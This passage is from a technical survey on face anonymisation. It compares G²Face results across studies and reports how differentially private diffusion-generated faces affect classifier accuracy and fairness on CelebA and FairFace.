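Results for G²Face differ greatly between tests. *Secure and reversible face anonymization with diffusion models* (2025) reports that three recognisers accepted 0.1% to 1.1% of faces altered by G²Face on Labeled Faces in the Wild. In Wei and colleagues' comparison, recognisers still matched 99% of G²Face's output to the originals at the same false accept rate. Wei and colleagues compared each altered face with the exact photograph it came from, which is easier to match than another photograph of the same person. That probably does not explain the whole difference, because CIAGAN had similar rates in their test and in Leibl and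 Mayer's. The researchers may also have run G²Face with different settings.

Wei and colleagues warn that a good HiFD score does not guarantee anonymity. They did not test Laplace noise, pixelisation or StablePrivacy, and they did not train models on the altered faces, so their comparison cannot show which of these methods produces the best training data.

### Training a generator with differential privacy

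The replacement faces themselves can be a privacy risk, because a generator sometimes memorises people from its training data. Leibl and Mayer suggest creating their library with a differentially private generator in future. A publisher could also release only images made by such a generator.

Archbold, Hassan and Cheung (2026), in *Not All Minorities Are Equal*, tested how useful this output is. They trained a diffusion model on 100,000 computer-rendered faces, which raise no privacy concerns, then used DP-SGD to adapt some of its layers to real photographs from CelebA or FairFace. The adapted model generated a new dataset with the same labels as the original, and they trained a classifier on it. The table shows the classifier's AUC on real photographs. AUC is the chance that the classifier scores a picture with an attribute higher than one without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

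| Dataset and measure | No privacy | ε = 10 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, accuracy | 0.853 | 0.794 | 0.693 |
| CelebA, AUC | 0.891 | 0.789 | 0.548 |
| FairFace, accuracy | 0.593 | 0.344 | 0.279 |
| FairFace, AUC | 0.872 | 0.595 | 0.514 |

At ε = 1, the classifier learned very little from the generated faces. Its AUC on CelebA was 0.548, so it could barely distinguish faces with an attribute from faces without it. Its accuracy of 0.693 is weak evidence of learning, because many of the 40 attributes are rare and a classifier that always answered "no" would often be right. On FairFace, the classifier predicted race (seven groups), gender (two) and age (nine groups). Its average accuracy over the three tasks was 0.279, compared with about 0.25 for guessing.

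The results at ε = 10 on CelebA are more encouraging, because this ε covers a whole photograph. For the same ε per photograph, DP-Pix would need enough noise to destroy the face. But DP-SGD still requires a trusted party to hold the originals. CelebA also has about 20 photographs per person, so by simple addition, an ε of 10 per photograph becomes about 200 for a typical person.

The guarantee in this experiment also did not cover the labels, because Archbold and colleagues reused the exact labels of the private photographs to make the generated datasets comparable. A publisher who released those labels would reveal up to 40 attributes for every real photograph, which could be enough to single some people out. To avoid this, the publisher would have to generate the labels privately too. The generated faces also could not train a face recogniser, because the labels describe attributes instead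 of identities.

On FairFace at ε = 10, privacy tended to reduce AUC by a larger percentage for rarer groups. The correlation between a group's share of the dataset and its percentage loss was −0.73. At ε = 1 the correlation disappeared, probably because the classifier did little better than chance for almost every group.

Rarity does not explain all the differences. On CelebA, an attribute's frequency had no clear relationship with the loss at either ε. On FairFace, people aged 20–29 and Latino or Hispanic people each made up more than 15% of the dataset, but the AUC for both groups fell by more than 20%. Smiling, a common attribute in CelebA, also had a large loss. Archbold and colleagues suggest that the noise more easily destroys attributes visible in only a small part of the face. If so, adding more photographs of rare groups would not be enough to prevent unequal losses.
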